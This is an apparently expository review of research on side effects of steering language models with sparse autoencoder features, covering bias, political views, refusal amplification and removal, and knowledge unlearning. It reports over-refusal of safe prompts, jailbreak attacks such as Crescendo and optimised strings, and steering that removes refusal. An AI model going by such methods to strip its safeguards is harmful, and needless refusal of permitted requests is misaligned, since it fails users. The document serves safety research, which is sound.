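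A feature for "positive sentiment" can raise the model's reading of "past tense" without making the model misjudge the tense of cheerful sentences, because another feature can cancel its contribution. Suppose two features, with strengths $p$ and $q$, fire equally on every positive sentence, and a later layer computes past tense as $t + 0.4p - 0.4q$, where $t$ is the strength of a past-tense feature. On ordinary text $p = q$, so the reading is $t$. If a researcher clamps $p$ to 5 on a sentence where both were at 1, the past-tense reading rises by 1.6, although the sentence's tense hasn't changed. Concepts that several features share are especially prone to this side effect, because steering one of the features breaks a balance that always holds in ordinary text.

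### Testing whether features are separate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested the whole argument on sentences whose concepts they knew. They wrote a grammar that generates random English sentences and labels each one for four concepts, which are voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences. They could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from 0 to 1 by including more positive sentences about science.

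The study ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations. These included ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences.

To check the premise that each feature has one concept, they trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the features and recorded how much each classifier relied on each feature. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$, the feature's disentanglement is

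$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature that helps to predict only one concept scores 1, and a feature that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With four concepts, a feature that is 90% about one and 10% about another scores 0.77. Completeness uses the same formula with the roles reversed, so it is high when one feature is enough to predict a concept.

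All the SAE designs had high disentanglement, meaning that most features were about one concept, but fairly low completeness, meaning that each concept was split over several features. Classifiers usually needed about ten features before adding more made little difference, and those using ReLU SAEs needed still more. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would be because one feature was too small a part of its concept to change the concept.

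### What steering did to the other concepts

For each value, such as "science" or "past", Mueller and colleagues picked the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly. They clamped that feature to 5 times its highest activation in the training set and added the SAE's error back. They then used probes on the model's final layer to estimate how far each value had moved in log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives the value.

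Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when a researcher steers the feature for value $i$, and let $G_i$ be all the values of the same concept as $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin G_i} |S_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \notin G_i} |S_{ji}|}$$

Steering selectivity is high when steering the "science" feature changes "science" far more than it changes tense, voice or sentiment. Steering independence is high when "science" responds far more to its own feature than to the features for tense, voice and sentiment. Both scores exclude the other domains because raising the probability of one domain must lower the rest.

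Steering raised the target values but also moved many others. The table gives the average selectivity for each kind of SAE, followed by a rough conversion to the average side effect as a percentage of the intended change. The conversion assumes that the target value is compared with eight others.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (43%) | 0.25 (50%) |
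| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (40%) | 0.29 (43%) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (15%) | 0.45 (28%) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (24%) | 0.67 (19%) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (43%) | 0.37 (34%) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (25%) | 0.36 (35%) |

The scores need this conversion because they have no upper limit, so a score of 1 is not perfect. A selectivity of 0.3 means that the changes in the other values add up to 3.3 times the intended change. There are seven other values for a domain, eight for a sentiment, and nine for a tense or voice. With eight, each would change by an average of about 42% of the intended change. If steering moves the target from a probability of 50% to 98%, a typical other value starting at 50% would move to about 84% or 16%. At the best average selectivity, 0.84, it would move only to about 64% or 36%.

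Some features were much more selective than their group's average. The most selective scored 1.29, which corresponds to an average side effect of about 10%. Average independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so concepts also tended to respond to other concepts' features.

These side effects are on arbitrary concepts rather than close neighbours. Tense and sentiment, for example, have little to do with each other in meaning. The scores leave out the nearest neighbours in the experiment, which are siblings such as "science" and "news". Some of the side effects may still reflect associations that the language models learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing probably uses the passive voice more often than fantasy does.

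Mixing of correlated concepts in the SAE can't be the main explanation. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the selectivity of TopK SAEs in Pythia-70M but raised it in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall pattern of side effects stayed much the same. Steered text tended to change in several concepts at once only when the correlation was complete. For example, steering Gemma-2-2B towards science after "Once upon a time" produced a girl with congenital heart disease, and she was also "brave" when the SAE's training data had mentioned science only in positive sentences.

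### Effects that add up can still overlap

Two features are disjoint, in the terminology of Mueller and colleagues, if their effects don't interact. Steering both at once then has the same effect as steering each separately and adding the results:

$$\Delta_{i+j} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j$$

Here each $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds of the same value. They tested this for the values "science" and "positive", pairing each value's own feature with an unrelated one. The strengths ranged from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sums predicted the combined changes almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00.

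So the features were disjoint but not selective. For example, suppose the "science" feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 0.8 and the "positive" feature lowers them by 0.5. If steering both raises them by 0.3, the sum of the separate effects, the features are perfectly disjoint, but neither is selective because each changes the log-odds of past tense.

Disjointness says little about overlap because any linear readout produces it. If $R(x) = \langle w, x \rangle$, then

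$$R(x + \alpha d_i + \beta d_j) - R(x) = \alpha \langle w, d_i \rangle + \beta \langle w, d_j \rangle$$

for every pair of directions, even identical ones. Passing the test shows that the later layers respond to the two pushes in an almost linear way. It doesn't show that the pushes affect different things. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't establish that two mechanisms are independent by showing that their subspaces or circuits do not interact. They have to intervene and look at what changes.

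The $R^2$ could also be near 1 despite a small interaction. If the unrelated feature has a tenth of the main feature's effect, the $R^2$ could stay near 0.98 even if the unrelated feature's effect disappeared whenever both were active. An interaction that removed a side effect of 42% would be much easier to see, so the result does rule out interactions of that size. A researcher who has measured the side effects of several features one at a time can therefore estimate the effect of steering them together.

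### How far the objections go

Five times the maximum activation is well outside a feature's natural range, although Templeton and colleagues often steered Claude 3 Sonnet at least that hard. Weaker steering might be more selective, but Mueller and colleagues scored selectivity only at a strength of 5 and used other strengths only to test disjointness. To first order, the ratio of side effects to intended change would be the same at any strength. The error in that estimate, which comes from curvature in the later layers, would be about 25 times smaller at a strength of 1. The additivity result makes large interactions between features unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about curvature along a single feature's own direction.

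Another possible weakness is the choice of feature, because a feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a large gap between detection and control when it compared features' scores with the effects of very small pushes along their directions. For the features with the largest scores, the score was about 130 to 400 times the steering effect and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs.

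Mueller and colleagues addressed this objection by repeating their experiment with features chosen by gradient, which estimates each feature's effect on the final probe. These features changed the concepts more but were slightly less selective. Choosing features by their effect on one concept evidently does not exclude features that also affect others.

A more serious concern is that the probes may be unreliable on steered activations. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so a change in sentiment alone shouldn't have affected the tense probe. But that check used ordinary activations, and a linear probe gives a reading for any activation, however unusual. Mueller and colleagues show a few steered texts but did not count how often steering changed the tense or voice of what the model wrote. They also did not compare the probe scores with those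 from steering in random directions, so some of the change may come from general damage to the activations.

The ReLU SAEs, which had some of the lowest selectivity scores, were also unusually dense. Between 41% and 50% of their features were active at once, compared with fewer than 1% in the public SAEs that Mueller and colleagues used for comparison. The TopK SAEs were far sparser than the ReLU ones and more selective. But sparsity can't fully explain selectivity, since the SSAE for Pythia-70M had only about 1% of its features active and still scored 0.29 at low correlation. The steering scores do not cover the public SAEs.

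Finally, the test is narrow, covering only four concepts in sentences from a grammar. Mueller and colleagues kept the same conclusion when they published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, and they describe it as a study of when steering fails, not of how often it fails in practice. One clear failure under favourable conditions is enough to support the argument at the start of this section, but estimating how large the side effects usually are would require more concepts and SAEs trained on ordinary text.

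### How output probabilities link concepts

Part of the overlap comes from the last step of the model, which turns scores into probabilities that must add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the next word a 30% probability of being "king", 10% "queen", 10% "waiter", 30% "waitress" and 20% "friend". To change male to female, a researcher uses a direction that adds 2 to the score of each female word and nothing to the others. The probability of "friend" still falls, even though its score hasn't changed, because "queen" and "waitress" now take a larger share of the total.

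An ideal edit would move probability from "king" to "queen" and from "waiter" to "waitress". The two royal words would still have 40% between them, the two restaurant words 40%, and "friend" 20%. Adding the direction instead multiplies the weight of each female word by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1. The restaurant words rise to 65%, the royal words fall to 29%, and "friend" falls to 6%. The text is now more likely to be about restaurants because "waitress" was more likely than "queen" to begin with, even though the direction has nothing to do with restaurants.

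*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) defines off-target change as change in the distribution that remains when the target concept is ignored. It proves that dual steering changes the target concept with the least effect on that distribution. Ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activation, has no such guarantee. This source of side effects would therefore remain even if an SAE found exactly the right direction, but a different steering method could reduce it.

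### Changing one attribute of a city

*Ravel* (2024) comes closer to testing neighbouring concepts by using real facts. It introduced a dataset for checking whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For cities, the attributes include country, language and continent. These are neighbours because they appear together in text, and often because one helps determine another.

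Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test to SAEs:

1. Encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Train a mask that decides which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. Decode the edited features and put the result back into the model.
4. Check whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) and still gives its language as French (the isolation score).
5. Average the two scores.

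The average of the cause and isolation scores can mislead. An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and a perfect isolation score, so it averages 0.5. An edit that always changes the country but disturbs half of the other attributes averages 0.75. The isolation score is therefore the better measure of side effects. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, reports an isolation score of 0.65 and describes it as better than those of the other designs it tested. A score of 0.65 still leaves considerable room for unwanted changes.

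The test penalises some changes that should happen. The version used by Hoang and colleagues includes continent among the attributes that must stay the same when the country changes. But if Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia. A model that outputs that Paris is in Japan and in Europe would get full marks for isolation, despite the contradiction between those claims. By the definition of a side effect used here, the change of continent is entailed, while a change of language is only associated. The test measures whether the model's attributes can be changed separately, even when they should change together.

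It also provides little information about single features, because the mask can copy any number of them. For the country of a city, Hoang and colleagues' masks selected 12,900 features in a ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Even the smallest of these sets is about 4% of the dictionary.

The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced both splitting and absorption in TopK-type SAEs, but their scores on this test stayed about the same. If those two faults caused most of the interference between attributes, reducing them should have improved the scores. However, the mask can gather the fragments of a split concept, so the test may not be sensitive to splitting.

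*Ravel* also introduced a method that uses labels to find a representation of each attribute spread over many neurons, and trains it to meet several causal requirements at once. This method had the best results on the dataset for the language model Llama2-7B. This suggests that at least some of the interference comes from the methods and not from the model, since training directly for separate effects reduces it.

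### The same feature can have different effects in different prompts

So far each feature has had one set of side effects. But the experiment by Hoang and colleagues described earlier found that removing a factual feature rarely changes the next-token scores in a consistent direction across prompts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, also looks for other patterns in these changes. For each feature they used up to 64 contexts, scaled each change in the scores to a vector $v$ of length 1, and calculated the average cosine between pairs:

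$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \langle v_a, v_b \rangle$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. A feature has a single direction of effect if $C$ is at least 0.80 and it passes some further checks. If not, the analysis looks for other patterns, such as effects that lie on one line but point in opposite ways, effects that form several clusters, or effects that stay within a few dimensions. Effects with no such pattern may count as diffuse. Where the evidence fits none of these descriptions, the geometry is undefined.

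The table shows results for the features that the masks selected for a city's country. Hoang and colleagues judged only features with at least eight usable contexts.

| Pattern of effects | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line with opposite signs, or several clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| A few dimensions, at least approximately | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
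| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total judged | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

They also examined features that help the model use information from the prompt. The tasks included copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier, translating words after a few examples, and applying made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". They selected features active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Of 239 such cases across the tasks and SAEs, 3 had a single direction, 3 stayed within a few dimensions, 74 were diffuse and 159 were undefined.

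Removing nine of these features from a TopK SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The direction of their effects changes from prompt to prompt because the right answer changes. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

The factual features are the more surprising case, but the large undefined group limits what one can conclude. This group includes 62% of the judged features in the ReLU SAE, 38% in the TopK SAE and 43% in the Matryoshka SAE, as well as two-thirds of the in-context cases. Undefined features can still have fairly consistent effects. If a feature's effects had an average pairwise cosine of 0.6, it would miss the cut-off for a single direction, yet each effect would have a cosine of about 0.77 with their shared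 direction. The cosine also weights every token equally, so changes among tokens the model would never choose can hide a consistent effect on the few it might choose. Very few features have nearly identical effects everywhere, but many more could have effects that are similar enough for some purposes.

Changing one feature can therefore affect different neighbouring concepts in different prompts. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a feature for "France". Removing it might make other countries such as "Japan" more likely in one prompt, shift the model towards "Spanish" in another, and change only the grammar in a third. They offer this as an explanation of the pattern but did not measure it, since they recorded changes over the whole vocabulary and did not track particular neighbours.

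If side effects depend on the prompt, a test that uses only one kind of prompt can easily miss them. Suppose suppressing "France" disturbs "Spanish" in a fifth of all prompt templates. A researcher who tries ten prompts from one randomly chosen template has an 80% chance of missing the effect. With ten prompts from ten different templates, that chance falls to about 11%.

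## What happened when single features were amplified

Sentiment and tense were convenient for testing whether steering is selective, but nobody needs to control them for safety. Other researchers have amplified features for prejudice, political views and refusal, then checked what else changed. Duan notes that researchers usually discover side effects only through such checks after the intervention.

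### Bias scores in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with measurements, and this report uses "off-target effects" in the same sense as that paper. The researchers chose 29 features from the dictionary of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. They added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20 and ran the same tests at each strength. MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (questions on biomedical research) measured general ability. BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups, measured nine kinds of social bias. The researchers also asked the model for its opinions on abortion and immigration.

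Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and measured bias only within it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) object in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that accuracy would also remain stable if the features had very little effect at these strengths. However, some of the features clearly had large effects within this range.

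Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Age bias is closely related to gender bias, so its increase is a side effect on a neighbouring concept. Anthropic adds that the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age bias, so this side effect would have been hard to predict from the texts that activate it.

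Surprisingly, amplifying "awareness" of gender bias made the model score as more biased. A feature's label describes the topic of the texts that activate it, not how it changes the model's output. The steered model may also bring up gender so often that the test counts its answers as biased. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unsteered model offered six endings, some with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At strength 5, the model used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At strength 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

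Anthropic does not specify in the post or its appendix whether the 10% and 13% are percentage points or relative changes. If the age score started at 20%, a 13-point rise would take it to 33%, but a 13% relative rise would take it only to 22.6%. Percentage points seem more likely, because Anthropic describes a fall in political answers from 25% to nearly 0% as a decrease of 25%. The 10% and 13% figures also cover the full range from −5 to 5, so they combine the effects of suppressing and amplifying the feature.

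Amplifying a feature for neutrality, or one for "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories. Raising the "multiple perspectives" feature from strength 0 to 5 lowered the age score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without making the model less accurate on BBQ. Amplifying the neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly. Features with such broad effects are useful for reducing every kind of bias, but they would be poor tools for changing only one.

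The measurements were noisy, as Anthropic acknowledges. The researchers estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples per question. If the model gives an answer half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but small side effects could still go unnoticed. Some apparent side effects could also be due to chance, since 29 features and nine bias scores give 261 combinations. The steering also affected the user's question as well as the model's answer, so some changes may come from how the model processed the question.

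### Abortion, immigration and the comparison with prompts

The effects on political answers were larger. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, while a feature for left-wing politics lowered it by 47. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 for a feature about immigration. The immigration feature may have been too narrow to shift these answers much. Durmus describes it as firing on the idea that foreigners take jobs from native workers.

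Some of the 21.6 points could be an associated change, since people's views on the two issues often go together. Anthropic did not compare the shift with survey data, but it did compare steering with prompting. The researchers told the model to hold one of five views on abortion, from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition, and recorded its answers on both issues. They did the same with five views on immigration. The table shows how much the answers differed when the model was told to hold opposite views, calculated from the percentages in the appendix.

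| Intervention | Shift on its own issue | Shift on the other issue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, −5 to 5 | 50 points | 21.6 points | 0.43 |
| Moderate abortion prompts | 70.2 points | 35.2 points | 0.50 |
| Strong abortion prompts | 55.0 points | 7.6 points | 0.14 |
| Moderate immigration prompts | 47.6 points | 22.3 points | 0.47 |
| Strong immigration prompts | 48.8 points | 12.3 points | 0.25 |

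Amplifying the feature was about as specific as using the moderate prompts, and Anthropic also tentatively concludes that the two methods are comparable. Prompting doesn't use an SAE, so a faulty dictionary can't be the only reason views on abortion and immigration move together, and the model itself seems to link them.

Prompts can have strange side effects too, and one of them makes the ratio of 0.14 look better than it should. When told to support abortion rights strongly, the model gave 40.9% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16.3% when told to support them moderately. An association between support for abortion rights and support for immigration would predict a decrease. The increase happened to make the difference between the two strong prompts small.

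### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

A developer might amplify refusal so that a model turns down more harmful requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on an early layer, asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each of these features to 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts. Feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

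The table shows the effects of steering in the full tests. WildGuard includes harmful requests disguised as role-play or research. The safe prompts in XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", only sound harmful. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. For the last column, steering was applied only to prompts that a separate classifier had first labelled unsafe.

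| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Clamped to 12 on unsafe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
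| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Steering also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another model builds up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. Clamping the feature to 12 reduced the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. A system prompt about safety reduced it to 29.4% with almost no loss on the benchmarks, but raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts to 55.2%.

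The refusals of safe prompts are unsurprising, because clamping raises the feature on every prompt, harmful or not, and the feature seems to represent refusing rather than recognising harm. These refusals are a side effect if the goal is to make the model refuse harmful requests, since they affect a very close neighbouring concept, requests that resemble harmful ones. If the goal is to make the model refuse more, they are part of the intended change.

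The losses on knowledge and maths are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the steered model was answering the questions incorrectly. On MMLU, it chose answer C far more often than any other. Its accuracy in high-school world history fell from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy also fell in subjects with no connection to anything harmful. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, without any steering, changed the three benchmark scores by only about 1 to 3 points, so the SAE's errors do not explain the losses.

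### Damage that has little to do with the concept

To test whether refusal itself was responsible, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. The model then credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" and answered a question about cancelling a phone subscription with Kant's theory of the self. Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases by more than it had with the refusal feature.

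Some of the damage to arithmetic is probably a general effect of amplifying a feature this strongly, and that part is not evidence about how the model relates refusal to arithmetic. If the model used the same mechanisms for both, amplifying refusal might damage arithmetic, but that would not explain why amplifying philosophy does too. Both interventions make a large change to the activations at every token, early in the model. A change that size can take activations far from their normal range, and later layers may then handle them badly whatever the feature represents.

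The philosophy feature also affected how often the model refused. In the initial search, clamping it to 12 reduced refusals of unsafe prompts from 57.5% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 5.8% to 30%. Some of this may be measurement error, since a classifier could easily label a digression about Kant as a refusal, or a lecture on the concept of sabotage as help with sabotage.

A single philosophy feature is a limited control, however. The damage also depended on which feature was amplified. When clamped to 12, feature 20528, another refusal feature, left GSM8K accuracy at 76.9%, while feature 22373 reduced it to 35.6%. The clamp value can't explain that difference.

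But the size of the push clearly mattered. Raising the clamp on feature 22373 from 10 to 12 increased the push by about a fifth, but it tripled the drop in MMLU score, from 10 points to 33, and nearly quadrupled the drop in GSM8K score, from 13 points to 47. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by only 5 points. Llama 3.1 8B was even more sensitive. Raising the clamp on one of its refusal features from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 2 points and cut GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 7%. The first-order estimate, in which effects grow in proportion to the push, fails in this range.

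Weaker amplification of two features did much less damage. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 22373 and 20528 to 5 at the same time and tested Phi-3 Mini against an attack that adds an optimised string to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 8%, while MMLU accuracy was 64.2% and GSM8K accuracy was 83.7%. They had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better. With both features clamped to 12, MMLU accuracy fell to 26%, about the level of guessing, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 8%.

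### Which behaviours change together

Benchmarks such as MMLU can detect general damage, but they don't measure whether a model has become more biased or more inclined to flatter its users. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested many such behaviours at once. They steered with dense directions rather than SAE features. Dense directions come from comparing a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and each direction may combine many features. They also removed refusal, which O'Brien and colleagues had amplified.

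The study used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each method tried to remove refusal, reduce hallucination (making things up or contradicting the text provided) or reduce bias. Siu and colleagues then measured the change on every dataset $d$ that tested some other behaviour, and combined the changes into one number:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

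Here $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$, and $n$ is the number of datasets. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so changes of 0 and 10 points combine to 7.1 rather than their average of 5. The table shows the results in percentage points, combined over the three models. "Social behaviours" are flattery, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person and trying to prolong conversations.

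| Behaviour that changed | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Some individual changes were much larger than these averages. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and refusal removal lowered scores on moral judgment by up to 26%. The averages for refusal also include three methods that hardly removed it, so a method that works probably has larger side effects than the averages in the table. Just over half of the 990 measured changes were for the worse, but these tended to be larger and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

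The direction of a side effect was often hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama, with shifts across all models ranging from 28% left to 25% right. In Llama, two methods that improved moral judgment also increased bias. The two kinds of bias in the study could also move in opposite directions. In Qwen, reducing the use of stereotypes when answering questions could make the model agree more often with openly toxic statements.

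Reasoning barely changed, whereas Phi-3 Mini's maths performance collapsed. A likely reason is that Siu and colleagues discarded any steering setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much. If so, much of the damage in Phi-3 Mini may have come from steering too strongly, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

The numbers don't carry over to single SAE features, but one conclusion does. Splitting, absorption and other dictionary faults can't explain these side effects, because no dictionary was used. Either the directions included more than their targets, or the models link the behaviours. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but did not test it. Their scores for social behaviours are rough, because each of those datasets has only about 110 prompts and another language model judged the answers.

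### Steering only when it is needed

Most requests to a model are harmless, so a refusal feature does not need to be amplified all the time. The last column of the Phi-3 Mini table shows the results when it was amplified only for prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Nearly all the benchmark losses disappeared, and most of the gain in refusals remained. The gain was smaller because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts. The setup may have been unusually favourable, because the classifier and the WildGuard prompts came from the same team, and the classifier also judged whether the model had refused those prompts.

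Siu and colleagues instead steered only when the model's activations on a prompt were similar enough to a reference direction. Without this condition or the filter on strong settings, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better but often had more than twice the side effects. For refusal, adding the condition kept the full effect and reduced the side effects almost to the level seen with the filter. The condition worked badly for bias because the test questions resembled ordinary requests, so it often triggered steering when it should not have.

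Steering only when a condition is met limits how often side effects occur, but not how large they are when steering is on. After conditional steering against one kind of hallucination, Llama still complied with harmful requests more often, became much more biased and did worse on moral judgment.

### When the label is wrong

A mislabelled feature's normal effect can look like a side effect. Ronge and colleagues looked for such cases while trying to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public tools. They used Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had written the feature labels.

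The tests confirmed the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for sadness and for making lists also worked as their labels suggested.

Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It also fired on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead when describing a funeral. A feature labelled "Morocco" fired on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "exposure to hazards" also fired on camera exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about photography. In each case, the concepts have little in common except a string of letters.

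In other cases, amplifying a feature produced a neighbouring concept instead of the target at some or all strengths. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Amplifying a tennis feature at strength 1 changed this to soccer, with some basketball, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health made coffee the favourite drink at strength 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. A pigeon feature changed a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength shown.

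When features had similar labels, the labels did not show which one to choose. Layer 18 had five features about coffee, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues picked ten terms to suit each label, but fewer than half of the features responded most strongly to their own terms. Three features in different layers had identical labels but behaved differently when steered. One feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 97% of tokens, so even setting it to zero would alter how the model processes almost any text.

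These examples are all hand-picked, and Ronge and colleagues present them as a warning, not as an estimate of how often steering fails. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. This is a fair objection to trusting labels without testing them.

The coffin example is stronger evidence of side effects than the soccer and robin examples, because the feature fired on "coffin" before anyone steered it. But "coff" may be a fault of this particular feature, since the coffee feature in layer 18 did not fire on "coffin". The soccer and robin examples come from single continuations, and almost any small push might have replaced "baseball" with another common sport. Repeating the prompt many times with unrelated features amplified would show whether the tennis feature really favours soccer.

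## What happened when features were suppressed to remove knowledge

A developer could try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release by suppressing the features that carry it. The usual test is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If suppression removes only that knowledge, the model should score about 25% on WMDP, as it would by guessing among four answers, and do as well as before on everything else.

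Most attempts with SAEs follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on a forget set (text about the knowledge to remove) and on some harmless comparison text, and record how often each feature fires on each.
2. Discard every feature that fires on more than a small share of the comparison text, such as 1% of tokens.
3. From the rest, keep the features that fire most often on the forget set.
4. Whenever one of these features fires, replace its activation with a chosen value, usually a negative one.
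5. Test the model on questions about the target and on a retain set, the questions or texts on which it should perform as before.

The comparison text largely determines which neighbouring concepts are safe from suppression. Suppose a feature for cell biology fires on 0.5% of tokens in Wikipedia articles, but on 8% of tokens in both harmless and dangerous biology texts. If the comparison text comes from Wikipedia, the feature passes the 1% filter and the researcher suppresses it, whereas a comparison with harmless biology texts would exclude it from suppression.

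### Dangerous biology in two small models

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested the chat versions of two small models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B, on WMDP's biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answers, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma-2B.

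The first experiment used a single feature in Gemma-2B that fired on text about evolution, natural selection and mutation. On one question about these topics, the model originally gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and clamping it to −5 had very little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of the right answer began to fall, and at about −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with a probability above 99%. Accuracy on unrelated subjects did not fall even at −30.

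Zeroing may have failed because other features also carried the fact, but Farrell and colleagues did not check this. Under the negative clamp, the model became confident in a wrong answer rather than simply guessing, though across the 24 orders it was still right in 5, about as often as guessing would be. As a control, they clamped random features that were active on the same question. Some had no effect, and others removed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only features related to biology removed much knowledge with few side effects.

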